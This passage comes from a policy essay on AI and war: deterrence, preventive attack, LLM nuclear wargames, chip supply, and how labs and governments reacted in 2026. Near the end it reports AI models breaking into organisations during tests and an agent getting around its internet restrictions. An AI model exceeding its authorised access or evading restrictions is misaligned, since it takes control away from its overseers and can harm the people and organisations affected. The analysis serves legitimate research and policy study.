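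MAIM's most believable threats are the least likely to work. Most states would believe that a rival might hack their data centres, but a hack might delay them by only a few weeks. Bombing would do more damage, so a nuclear-armed target may doubt that anyone would dare. Mazarr says that the basic threat in MAIM isn't credible, and he expects it to fail as a deterrent. A state that hopes to finish before anyone can stop it may even speed up, which would leave less time for safety work.

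Hendrycks and colleagues' best reply is that hidden cyberattacks can do serious damage with little diplomatic fallout. States put up with a lot of hacking, but they might be less tolerant of an attack on a project they thought essential to their survival, especially one that also cut off power to a city. The target could also hack the attacker's data centres in return. If both sides stopped there, the exchange might slow AI without killing anyone, but a side that thought it was losing might escalate.

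### How likely a preventive attack is

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to routinely disable threatening AI projects. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), however, concludes that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. The two views are partly compatible, because a state can sabotage a project without starting a war.

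Burdette and Demelash also find that a state would be more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This fits the four-period example. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.9 now, but only 0.5 once its rival also has AGI. With the same prize and costs, war now is worth 345 to the leader and peace is worth at most 235. The leader's chances in a war may never be better. It also knows that AGI is real because it already has it, whereas a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly would have to attack based on a forecast.

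The leading state might be the one most tempted to attack, which complicates the case for racing, because its supporters usually assume that the leader will use its position to make the world safer. But the rival's nuclear weapons would still make a war devastating, and the leader would not be tempted if it thought its advantage would last.

The newsletter Import AI discussed the same research under its other title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It concluded that if belief in powerful AI makes leaders more willing to attack, experts who warn governments about it could make war more likely. But keeping governments ignorant would increase the risk of losing control of AI, since leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have no reason to guard against that.

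RAND exercises provide some evidence that beliefs about AGI affect how aggressively a government would respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government after the development of an imagined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. "More aggressive" need not mean an attack, and people in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences. Still, leaders who skip the usual procedures are more likely to act on bad intelligence.

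In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage also worries about speed. He argues that the usual reasons to think such wars unlikely are weaker for AI. The Cold War powers had years to work out how to live with nuclear weapons, but the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. A state that thinks it is running out of time might strike first on incomplete information.

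Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as medium and the risk of war as high in a world where threats of sabotage keep AI development slow. For a lightly regulated world like today's, they rate the risk of losing control as high and the risk of war as medium. These ratings are judgments, but they seem roughly right. Threats might give safety researchers more time, but they would also make war more likely. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely a loss of control is without the threats, which is what people disagree about most.

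### Newer alternatives to MAIM

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, models the race to AGI as a game between the United States and China. If they play it only once, the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. This is less reassuring than MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to be a sufficient deterrent. If they play repeatedly, each has more to gain from restraint, because the other can punish it later. But if one state's success would end the competition for good, the last round could closely resemble a game played only once.

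In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's progress without trying to stop it. Mueller was one of the three critics of MAIM. They recommend making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and building defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. In the four-period example, a country has less reason to attack before the shift if it will be harder to defeat afterwards. It would prefer peace if its chance of winning later were 0.3 rather than 0.1.

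This could make a war catastrophe less likely without anyone threatening an attack. It would do less to prevent a loss-of-control catastrophe because, by design, it doesn't change the pace of AI development. Better-protected data centres would also be harder for a rival to disable if their owner were about to lose control of its AI.

### Enforcing a treaty by force

Some people who want an international agreement on AI think it would need force behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They also doubt that a voluntary pause could work, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid.

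Brundage proposes a series of penalties for countries that break agreed safety and security standards. These countries could first lose access to advanced chips or have their chips switched off remotely. Tariffs, financial sanctions or an embargo could follow. A coalition of countries that kept the rules would threaten military action only in extreme cases, such as when a country helps weapons of mass destruction to spread or lets AI systems do high-risk research without human oversight.

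He admits that this may look only slightly different from a preemptive strike. But he argues that enforcement responds to the violation of a clear standard, whereas a preemptive strike happens partly because no such standard exists. This is a real advantage, because a treaty could set the threshold that Mazarr finds missing from MAIM, and inspectors could provide some of the information. The target could also avoid an attack by following the rules, while under MAIM a state may never be sure which projects its rivals will tolerate.

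Barnett and Scher's preferred plan also depends on enforcement. They want governments to build, and eventually use, an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They rate the risks of war and loss of control as low under this plan, but concede that it would be difficult to carry out. They presumably rate the risk of war as low because they assume the major powers would have agreed to the plan. A halt that some countries imposed on others would be more like MAIM.

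Force would be most credible against small states, which are unlikely to lead in AI. A coalition could bomb a data centre in one of them without risking a nuclear war, but attacking China or the United States would carry that risk. If either country broke the treaty, the coalition would have to rely mainly on the earlier penalties. Chip controls could be effective for now, since American, Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. They would be less effective against the United States, or against a China that made its own advanced chips. Brundage also suggests rewards for compliance, such as early access to the commercial benefits of AI, which could not be mistaken for an act of war.

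Verification is the other weak point. Inspectors can count chips, but Brundage doubts they could tell from outside what the chips are doing. He hopes a combination of special hardware and software will eventually solve this. Until then, a coalition could go to war over a violation that never happened. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist, even though UN inspectors had searched the country for them until days before the attack.

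## Whether automated warfare makes catastrophic escalation likelier

In a war fought with AI, a small clash could escalate into a catastrophe even if people never lost control of the AI. Leaders might have minutes to reconsider, rather than the months available to the governments that invaded Iraq on bad intelligence, and automated systems might already have done much of the fighting.

Maas and colleagues, like Clarke and Whittlestone, doubt that autonomous weapons would cause such a catastrophe by themselves. They cite the weapons' cost and the limits on how many could be built in the near term, and they see much more danger in AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons. The question is therefore mostly whether automation would make a conventional clash more likely to end in nuclear war.

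### How a clash could turn nuclear

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, patrol a disputed strait with armed drones.

1. One of B's drones swerves to avoid a flock of birds. A's software classifies the swerve as an attack, and A's drones shoot it down.
2. B has programmed its drones to return fire at once, because it expects to lose any drone that waits for orders. They hit the ship that controls A's drones and kill sixty sailors.
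3. A's cyber defences automatically disable the network that B's drones use. The same network carries warnings of missile attacks, so B loses part of its early-warning system.
4. B's analysis software treats the loss of early warning as a sign of a coming nuclear strike. It puts the chance of one at 70%.
5. B's president has ten minutes and no way to check the estimate. She orders mobile missiles out of their bases so that a strike can't destroy them.
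6. A's satellites detect the missiles moving, and A's software reports that B is preparing to launch. A's president orders a nuclear strike to destroy them first.

Nobody chose to start the fight. People make the last two decisions, and neither president acts irrationally given the information available, but software produced almost all of that information.

Most clashes would stop well short of a nuclear strike. If each of the five steps after the first had an even chance of following from the one before, a clash would end in a nuclear strike about 3% of the time. If automation raised each chance to 70%, the figure would be about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show how small changes at every step can compound into a large change in the overall risk.

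### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems start or escalate faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes, then recovered more than half of the loss within half an hour. Trading programs had sold because prices were falling, which made prices fall further.

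A flash crash comes from how trading programs interact, even though each program may work exactly as its designers intended. These interactions are hard to test in advance. Testing would be even harder for two armies, because neither would show the other its code.

Stock exchanges can also stop a crash in ways that armies can't stop an escalating war. During a crash in 2010, an automatic five-second pause in one important futures market gave prices time to steady, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. Nobody has the authority to pause both sides of a war, and deaths can't be reversed. One side could program its own drones to hold fire after a first exchange, but it might lose them if the other side didn't do the same.

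The analogy exaggerates the speed of most fighting, however. A program can sell shares in a fraction of a second, but ships and aircraft can take hours to reach a target. A flash war is most plausible in cyberspace or between forces that are already close together.

The risk of escalation also depends on what the systems are permitted to do. Maas and colleagues note that dozens of countries have for years used autonomous guns to protect their warships from incoming missiles. These guns are fairly unlikely to cause escalation because they only fire at what is about to hit the ship. B's drones are more dangerous because they can strike back at whoever controls the attacker. Maas and colleagues also expect armed forces to adopt AI more slowly than the rhetoric suggests, partly because early systems are unreliable and accidents make commanders cautious.

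### False warnings and trust in machines

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He was right, and the satellite warning had been triggered by sunlight reflected off clouds.

How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a system detects every real attack and also gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, only about one alarm in a thousand is real, so the officer should be very sceptical. But if a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to one in a hundred, about ten alarms in eleven are real. A flash war would therefore make false alarms more dangerous, even if it didn't make them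 more common, because officers would have more reason to believe them.

AI could make the alarms either more reliable or less. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI short of superintelligence might overlook things that people like Petrov grasp intuitively, and that adversaries can manipulate it. Leaders who don't recognise these weaknesses may trust it too much, as some Central Command staff reportedly did with Maven before the strike on the school in Minab.

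AI could also help an attacker break into the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret break-in might lead a state to enter a confrontation unaware that its forces were already compromised. If it discovered the break-in during a crisis, it might feel pressure to use its weapons quickly for fear of losing them.

### The first wargames with language models

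Researchers can't experiment with real nuclear crises, so they have had language models play out imaginary ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each game, eight copies of one model each ran a fictional nation for fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

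Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly by the end. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5's average score per nation rose from about 10 to 26. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the calm scenario, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, or about 1.2 attacks per game, since the eight nations took hundreds of actions in each game. For GPT-4-Base the share was about 7%, and its output justifying one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it."

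No people played this game, so it can't establish the claim in The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* that AI models are more likely than humans to escalate a conflict, even to nuclear war.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis scenario to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each of which simulated whole teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced a swarm of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players first set the rules for using a new AI weapon, then responded after it misfired and killed Chinese crew members. None of the 21 actions available over the two moves was nuclear.

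The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and less in others. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. After starting with de-escalatory actions, human teams turned aggressive in the second move 65% of the time, compared with 73% for teams simulated by GPT-4 and about 85% for those simulated by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

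Two other findings are more worrying for anyone seeking a model's advice. When the researchers added the president's orders, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats. Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change any model's choices.

Elbaum and Panter argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that the alarm about such results is overdone. They reran the calm version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

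This shows that careful users can reduce escalation a lot, at least with one model in one game. But the game still escalated, and Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A commander who thinks a cautious model is losing the war can delete the instruction.

### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crises

The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026), which had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then chose what it would actually do from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing.

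At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model used them or escalated further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

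The last column covers only three cases, and Gemini chose all-out war in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser escalation and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war. Payne had built in a 5–15% chance that any nuclear-level action would go one to three steps further than the player intended, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was a mistake. If the chance were 10% each time, twenty such actions would have an 88% chance of producing at least one accident. This is perhaps the most realistic part of the game, because a leader who plans to stop just short of catastrophe may not be able to.

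Threats rarely led opponents to de-escalate. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent did so only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, not even a minor concession.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and lost every open-ended game it played against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the time limit may not fully explain the difference. Even so, a model that looks safe in one test could be dangerous in another.

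Payne's rules encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further each turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne had no human players for comparison, and they might also have used nuclear weapons under these rules. He points out that no state has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but acknowledges that this may partly be luck.

### A larger test with a calmer result

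A later study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 151 situations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

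Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The two studies' figures are closer than they look. Payne counted games, which averaged about sixteen turns, or about thirty decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 45% of such games would include it, still well below 95%. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from Payne's rules and from his players having to respond to each other's escalation.

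The models' answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. The models recommended nuclear options about 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though this difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

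### What a simulated game can show

These experiments can reveal how models fail. They show that some models' positions on nuclear threats change for no good reason and that a deadline may make a cautious model aggressive. An armed force would want to know this before using a model as an adviser.

But the experiments can't show how likely a real crisis is to turn nuclear. Real leaders can consult allies, stall, or ask for more information, and they know that they and their families could die. Even the experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game risked nothing. In most of the experiments, the models made the decisions themselves, whereas a real president would probably treat a model's advice as one opinion among several.

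A more useful test would give human teams the same nuclear crisis with and without AI advice. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of how people and models work together, and for expert answers to their own questions. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that AI advice would make leaders more likely to start a nuclear war will remain weak.

### How AI could steady a crisis

AI could also make escalation less likely. If software can check a warning in one minute instead of six, a president with ten minutes to decide gains five more to think. The software might have detected that the fight over the drones had caused B's early-warning system to fail. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that AI could help monitor arms control agreements. It could search far more satellite images than human analysts, which would make cheating riskier, although a country accused of cheating might not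 trust its rival's software.

Fear and anger can also push leaders into rash decisions, and Rendall and colleagues think AI might be less prone to such distortions. But fear can hold people back too, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. Payne thinks fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and The Strategist argues that the instinct for self-preservation leads people to negotiate.

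Unmanned weapons can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike after hearing, by his own account, that it would kill about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of a drone. He would have been under much more pressure to retaliate if the aircraft had carried a crew. For the same reason, states might send drones where they wouldn't risk a pilot, so there could be more clashes, each less likely to escalate.

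The effect of AI depends on how states use it. Using it to check warnings and give leaders more time should lower the risk of escalation. Letting it retaliate without human approval should raise the risk, and military competition favours this use because a state that waits for a human decision may lose its forces to one that doesn't. Automated warfare therefore seems more likely to raise than lower the risk of a war catastrophe, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

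### Human control over nuclear launch

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. By August 2026, all but Israel and North Korea had said in some form that people would stay in control of decisions to use them, according to Jensen and colleagues. In February 2026 a senior American defence official told The Washington Post that keeping "a human in the loop" remained the Pentagon's policy, according to the reference article *Nuclear command and control*.

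These are policy statements, and no treaty binds all seven of the states that made them to keep them. The states also haven't agreed on what the statements mean. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) says there is little clarity about terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". One government might mean that a president weighs the evidence before deciding, while another might mean only that an officer can cancel an automatic launch.

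A state might also have reasons to abandon its promise. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system so that it could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Payne cites experiments suggesting that automating a nuclear threat may make it more credible because it reduces human control.

A promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches would cover only the final decision, even if every state kept it. Both presidents in the example gave their own orders, so neither would have broken it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, reports that armed forces may also be bringing AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Rules for those systems might do more than that promise to prevent a mistaken launch.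 For example, states could agree to keep nuclear warnings off networks that conventional forces use, and to stay out of each other's warning systems.

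## Whether a war would slow AI development or lead to controls

A war fought for reasons unrelated to AI might still make people less likely to lose control of AI. The war could destroy things that AI developers need, which would give safety researchers more time, or it could frighten governments into regulating AI. But a war big enough to do either could itself be a catastrophe.

### Taiwan and the supply of chips

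A war over Taiwan is the war most likely to slow AI without going nuclear. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips, mostly to designs by American firms such as Nvidia. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) describes TSMC as the only company making chips at the scale and precision that the leading AI models need.

The United States has pushed TSMC to build plants in Arizona. The first opened in late 2024 and was soon making chips for Nvidia. But in August 2025, those chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the last step in turning them into usable processors. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

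A blockade could stop chip production without damaging any plants, because Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and its chipmakers rely on foreign machines and chemicals. An invasion would probably do more lasting harm. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of the island's chip industry. China could capture what was left, but TSMC's lead comes partly from its engineers, who would have little reason to help.

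China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, so most versions of this war would not be over AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain China's main consideration, although fear of an American lead in AI could give it another reason to attack while the United States still depends on the island. The forum post's author thinks war could easily come before either government takes AGI seriously. The post cites bets on the prediction market Manifold that implied about a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, though the author considers the first figure a bit high.

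Published estimates of the recovery time vary widely. The post mentions a report estimating that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion predicting that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps fifteen years.

Both figures look doubtful. Twenty months seems short, even for rivals such as Samsung and Intel that already have advanced plants, because TSMC took more than four years after announcing its first Arizona plant in 2020 to start making advanced chips there. Fifteen years seems long, because factories outside Taiwan already make much better chips than anyone could in the early 2000s. Production could fall that far only if the war also wrecked those factories or cut off the specialised suppliers they share.

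### How much a shortage would delay AI

A halt in the supply of new chips would slow AI development but not stop it, because developers would still have their existing chips and researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of them. If new chips account for half of AI progress and better methods for the other half, a 20-month halt in supply would set AI back by ten months.

Some of that delay might not last. Researchers short of chips would have a strong reason to invent more efficient methods, and when supply recovered, developers could apply those methods to large amounts of new hardware. AI might then improve suddenly, which would be harder to manage than the same progress spread over several years.

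Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that losing Taiwan's chips in a war could let China catch up with the United States in AI or overtake it. The forum post's author is less sure, because China also gets much of its computing power from Taiwan, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China once a war began. American developers would still have the Arizona plant, whatever Intel could make, and a larger stock of existing chips than China's. If the American lead did shrink, Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that the leader would take fewer precautions to stay in front.

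A blockade might end in a settlement before much fighting. The United States could agree to loosen its export controls, or even let China have some of TSMC's technology, in return for peace. According to the post, a government that didn't expect AGI soon might consider this a small concession. Such a deal could narrow the gap between the two countries in AI without slowing either of them for long.

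### What a war would do to safety

Governments at war tend to start emergency programmes. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested an atomic bomb less than three years later. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after it became clear that Germany didn't have one and even after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. A wartime AI programme could also continue after the reason for starting it had gone.

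A programme like that could take over the remaining chips and have first choice of the best researchers. It would probably be secret, so outside experts couldn't check its safety tests, and officers waiting for a useful system would resent anyone who wanted more testing. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons around the time of a much smaller war, and it would presumably be less patient with such limits in a war with China.

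The forum post predicts that if leaders came to believe in AGI during the fighting, the likely results would be attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret Manhattan Projects, assassinations, and little room for safety research or coordination. It adds that the two countries could delay AGI significantly if they sabotaged each other hard enough. That would take a much more destructive war than one that interrupted the chip supply for a year or two.

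An invasion of Taiwan would probably end cooperation between the US and China at once, including discussions about AI safety. In August 2022, China cancelled talks with the US military on safety at sea and suspended talks on climate change just because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

These effects could outweigh the benefit of a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing control of superintelligence is 20% without a war, and that each extra year of safety research lowers it by two percentage points. A war adds three points by prompting a rushed military programme with weak safety rules, and two more by ending cooperation between the United States and China. The war would then have to delay superintelligence by more than two and a half years to reduce the overall risk.

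| Effect of the war | Gain from delay | Cost of the war's other effects | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | – | – | 20% |
| Ten-month delay | 1.7 points | 5 points | 23.3% |
| Four-year delay | 8 points | 5 points | 17% |
| Four-year delay, with safety research at half speed | 4 points | 5 points | 21% |

The delay has to last more than two and a half years to do any good, or more than five if secrecy and a shortage of staff and chips halve the speed of safety research. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks safety research is progressing quickly could choose others that make the war look helpful. But a delay doesn't make anyone safer by itself, and careful research is harder in wartime.

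Even the best case in the table does not count the war's own victims, and a 5% chance that the war goes nuclear could outweigh that case's three-point gain.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord called great-power war a "risk factor", meaning that it makes several other disasters more likely. Countries fighting for survival might build new kinds of weapons, abandon agreements and stop working together on shared dangers. Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if people knew the great powers would stay at peace. That is one philosopher's guess, but it shows why a single benefit, such as a chip shortage, is unlikely to decide whether war would reduce the overall risk.

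### Smaller wars

Most wars would not interrupt the chip supply. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) covers civil wars, proxy wars, and other conflicts in which great powers don't fight each other directly. It says that research on AI and war has almost entirely ignored such conflicts because a war between nuclear powers looks so much worse.

They set out to test whether smaller wars matter much less than great-power war. Their alternative is that the two are within a factor of ten in importance. They don't estimate the risk from great-power war, so they can't calculate the ratio. Instead, they ask whether smaller wars could plausibly lead to catastrophe by enough routes to make a factor of ten believable.

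They examine three risks of a smaller war: it could draw in the great powers, help terrorists carry out a catastrophic attack, or make people more likely to lose control of AI. They break each of the first two risks into factors that multiply together. For example, a smaller war becomes a great-power war only if great powers back opposing sides, the confrontation escalates, and nobody calms it.

A made-up example shows why the last factor matters. Suppose that great powers take opposing sides in 100 of 1,000 smaller wars. Twenty of these confrontations escalate, and diplomats calm eighteen, so two become great-power wars. If AI speeds up events so much that diplomats can calm only sixteen, the number of great-power wars doubles to four.

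Kempkey and colleagues use no such figures. They judge from earlier research and historical cases whether each factor is likely to rise, and they express their confidence with the standard probability terms of British intelligence. Their main findings are:

- **Great-power war.** More small wars would probably make one likelier. No Cold War proxy conflict became a direct war between the superpowers, but they credit this to communication, recognised limits and having hours to decide. AI could take away some of that time and make it harder for a great power to restrain the side it backs.
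- **Terrorism.** More small wars would probably increase the expected harm. Fighters learn practical skills in a war that they can't get from a chatbot, and AI could help them plan. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, although the skills that have spread so far are human ones.
- **Loss of control.** Small wars could increase this risk too, but the evidence is too speculative even for a rough model.

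The third finding is the most relevant to whether a war could prevent a loss of control. Kempkey and colleagues think an army under pressure might deploy AI before anyone had made it safe. A government short of officials might let AI run intelligence or administration, which would give a misaligned system more power and information. In the confusion of war, people might also fail to notice a problem or identify which system was responsible.

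Each of these effects could be reversed. Armies like reliable equipment, officials might use AI for help without letting it make decisions, and AI could make a battlefield easier to monitor. All three effects also depend on smaller states or armed groups getting AI capable enough to be dangerous.

Kempkey and colleagues warn that "likely" describes the direction of a change, not its size. Their paper therefore makes a decent case for further research but can't show that the effects of smaller wars come within a factor of ten of those of larger ones. It suggests that a smaller war would be a particularly bad way to prevent a loss of control over AI, since it could bring some of the haste and confusion of a great-power war without delaying AI development much.

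### Whether disasters lead to controls

The second hope is that a limited disaster would serve as a warning. People who ignore a forecast may respond to a visible harm, and a government that sees what badly controlled AI can do might regulate it before something worse happens. Three events from the last century show how differently governments can respond.

Gas killed around 90,000 people in the First World War and injured about a million more. In 1925 governments agreed to the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The main armies of the Second World War had large stocks of gas but hardly used it against each other.

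Poison gas is probably the best example of a warning that worked, but fear of retaliation may have done as much to prevent its use as the 1925 protocol that banned it. An 1899 declaration had already banned shells that spread poison gas, and it didn't stop the armies of the First World War. The 1925 protocol allowed states to keep making and storing gas, and many reserved the right to use it if attacked with it. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies that couldn't retaliate with gas.

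During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The two governments agreed on a hotline the following June, and it was working by the end of August 1963. That month they also signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they went on building weapons, and the Soviet arsenal grew from a few thousand warheads in 1962 to around 40,000 in 1986.

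The atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither trusted the other to keep its side of the bargain (Fearon's commitment problem), and the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s.

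The military advantage that states would have given up under each control explains these differences better than the number of deaths does. The Cuban crisis killed very few people and quickly led to a hotline, while the destruction of two cities led to an arms race. Gas had decided few battles, and a hotline gave away no advantage. Giving up the bomb would have meant giving up the most powerful weapon in the world, or the chance to get it.

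Soviet leaders saw Hiroshima as proof of what America could do to them, so they sped up their own nuclear programme. A disaster caused by an enemy's AI weapon could likewise lead a country to speed up its AI development. An accident that embarrassed both sides would be more likely to make them cooperate, and accidents like that can happen in peacetime.

Three cases can't establish a rule, and other events might suggest a different conclusion. Still, leaders who expect AI to bring a decisive advantage are likely to treat limits on it much as earlier leaders treated limits on the bomb, and they would find a hotline far easier to accept.

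### How AI companies responded in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was a limited, visible harm, so the months after it are a fair test of whether warnings lead to controls. In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

Both companies reacted within weeks. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier forms of training for several weeks.

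These pauses were short. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of hacking risk, though only a small group of testers got access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to take the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would too. The other two steps needed competitors and governments to agree. A few days later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down.

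On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. According to Reuters, it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Shelving a finished model is a sacrifice for a company competing with other developers, so the decision is some of the best evidence that warnings can change behaviour.

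A company's voluntary pause is weaker evidence that warnings lead to lasting controls, because the company can resume whenever it likes and has a reason to do so once a competitor gets ahead.

### How governments responded

The American government asked much less of the companies. At the end of September, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it had no legal force. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. He called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

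The same article quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about the danger of losing control of AI. So by late November, warnings had persuaded some politicians, but not those running the executive branch.

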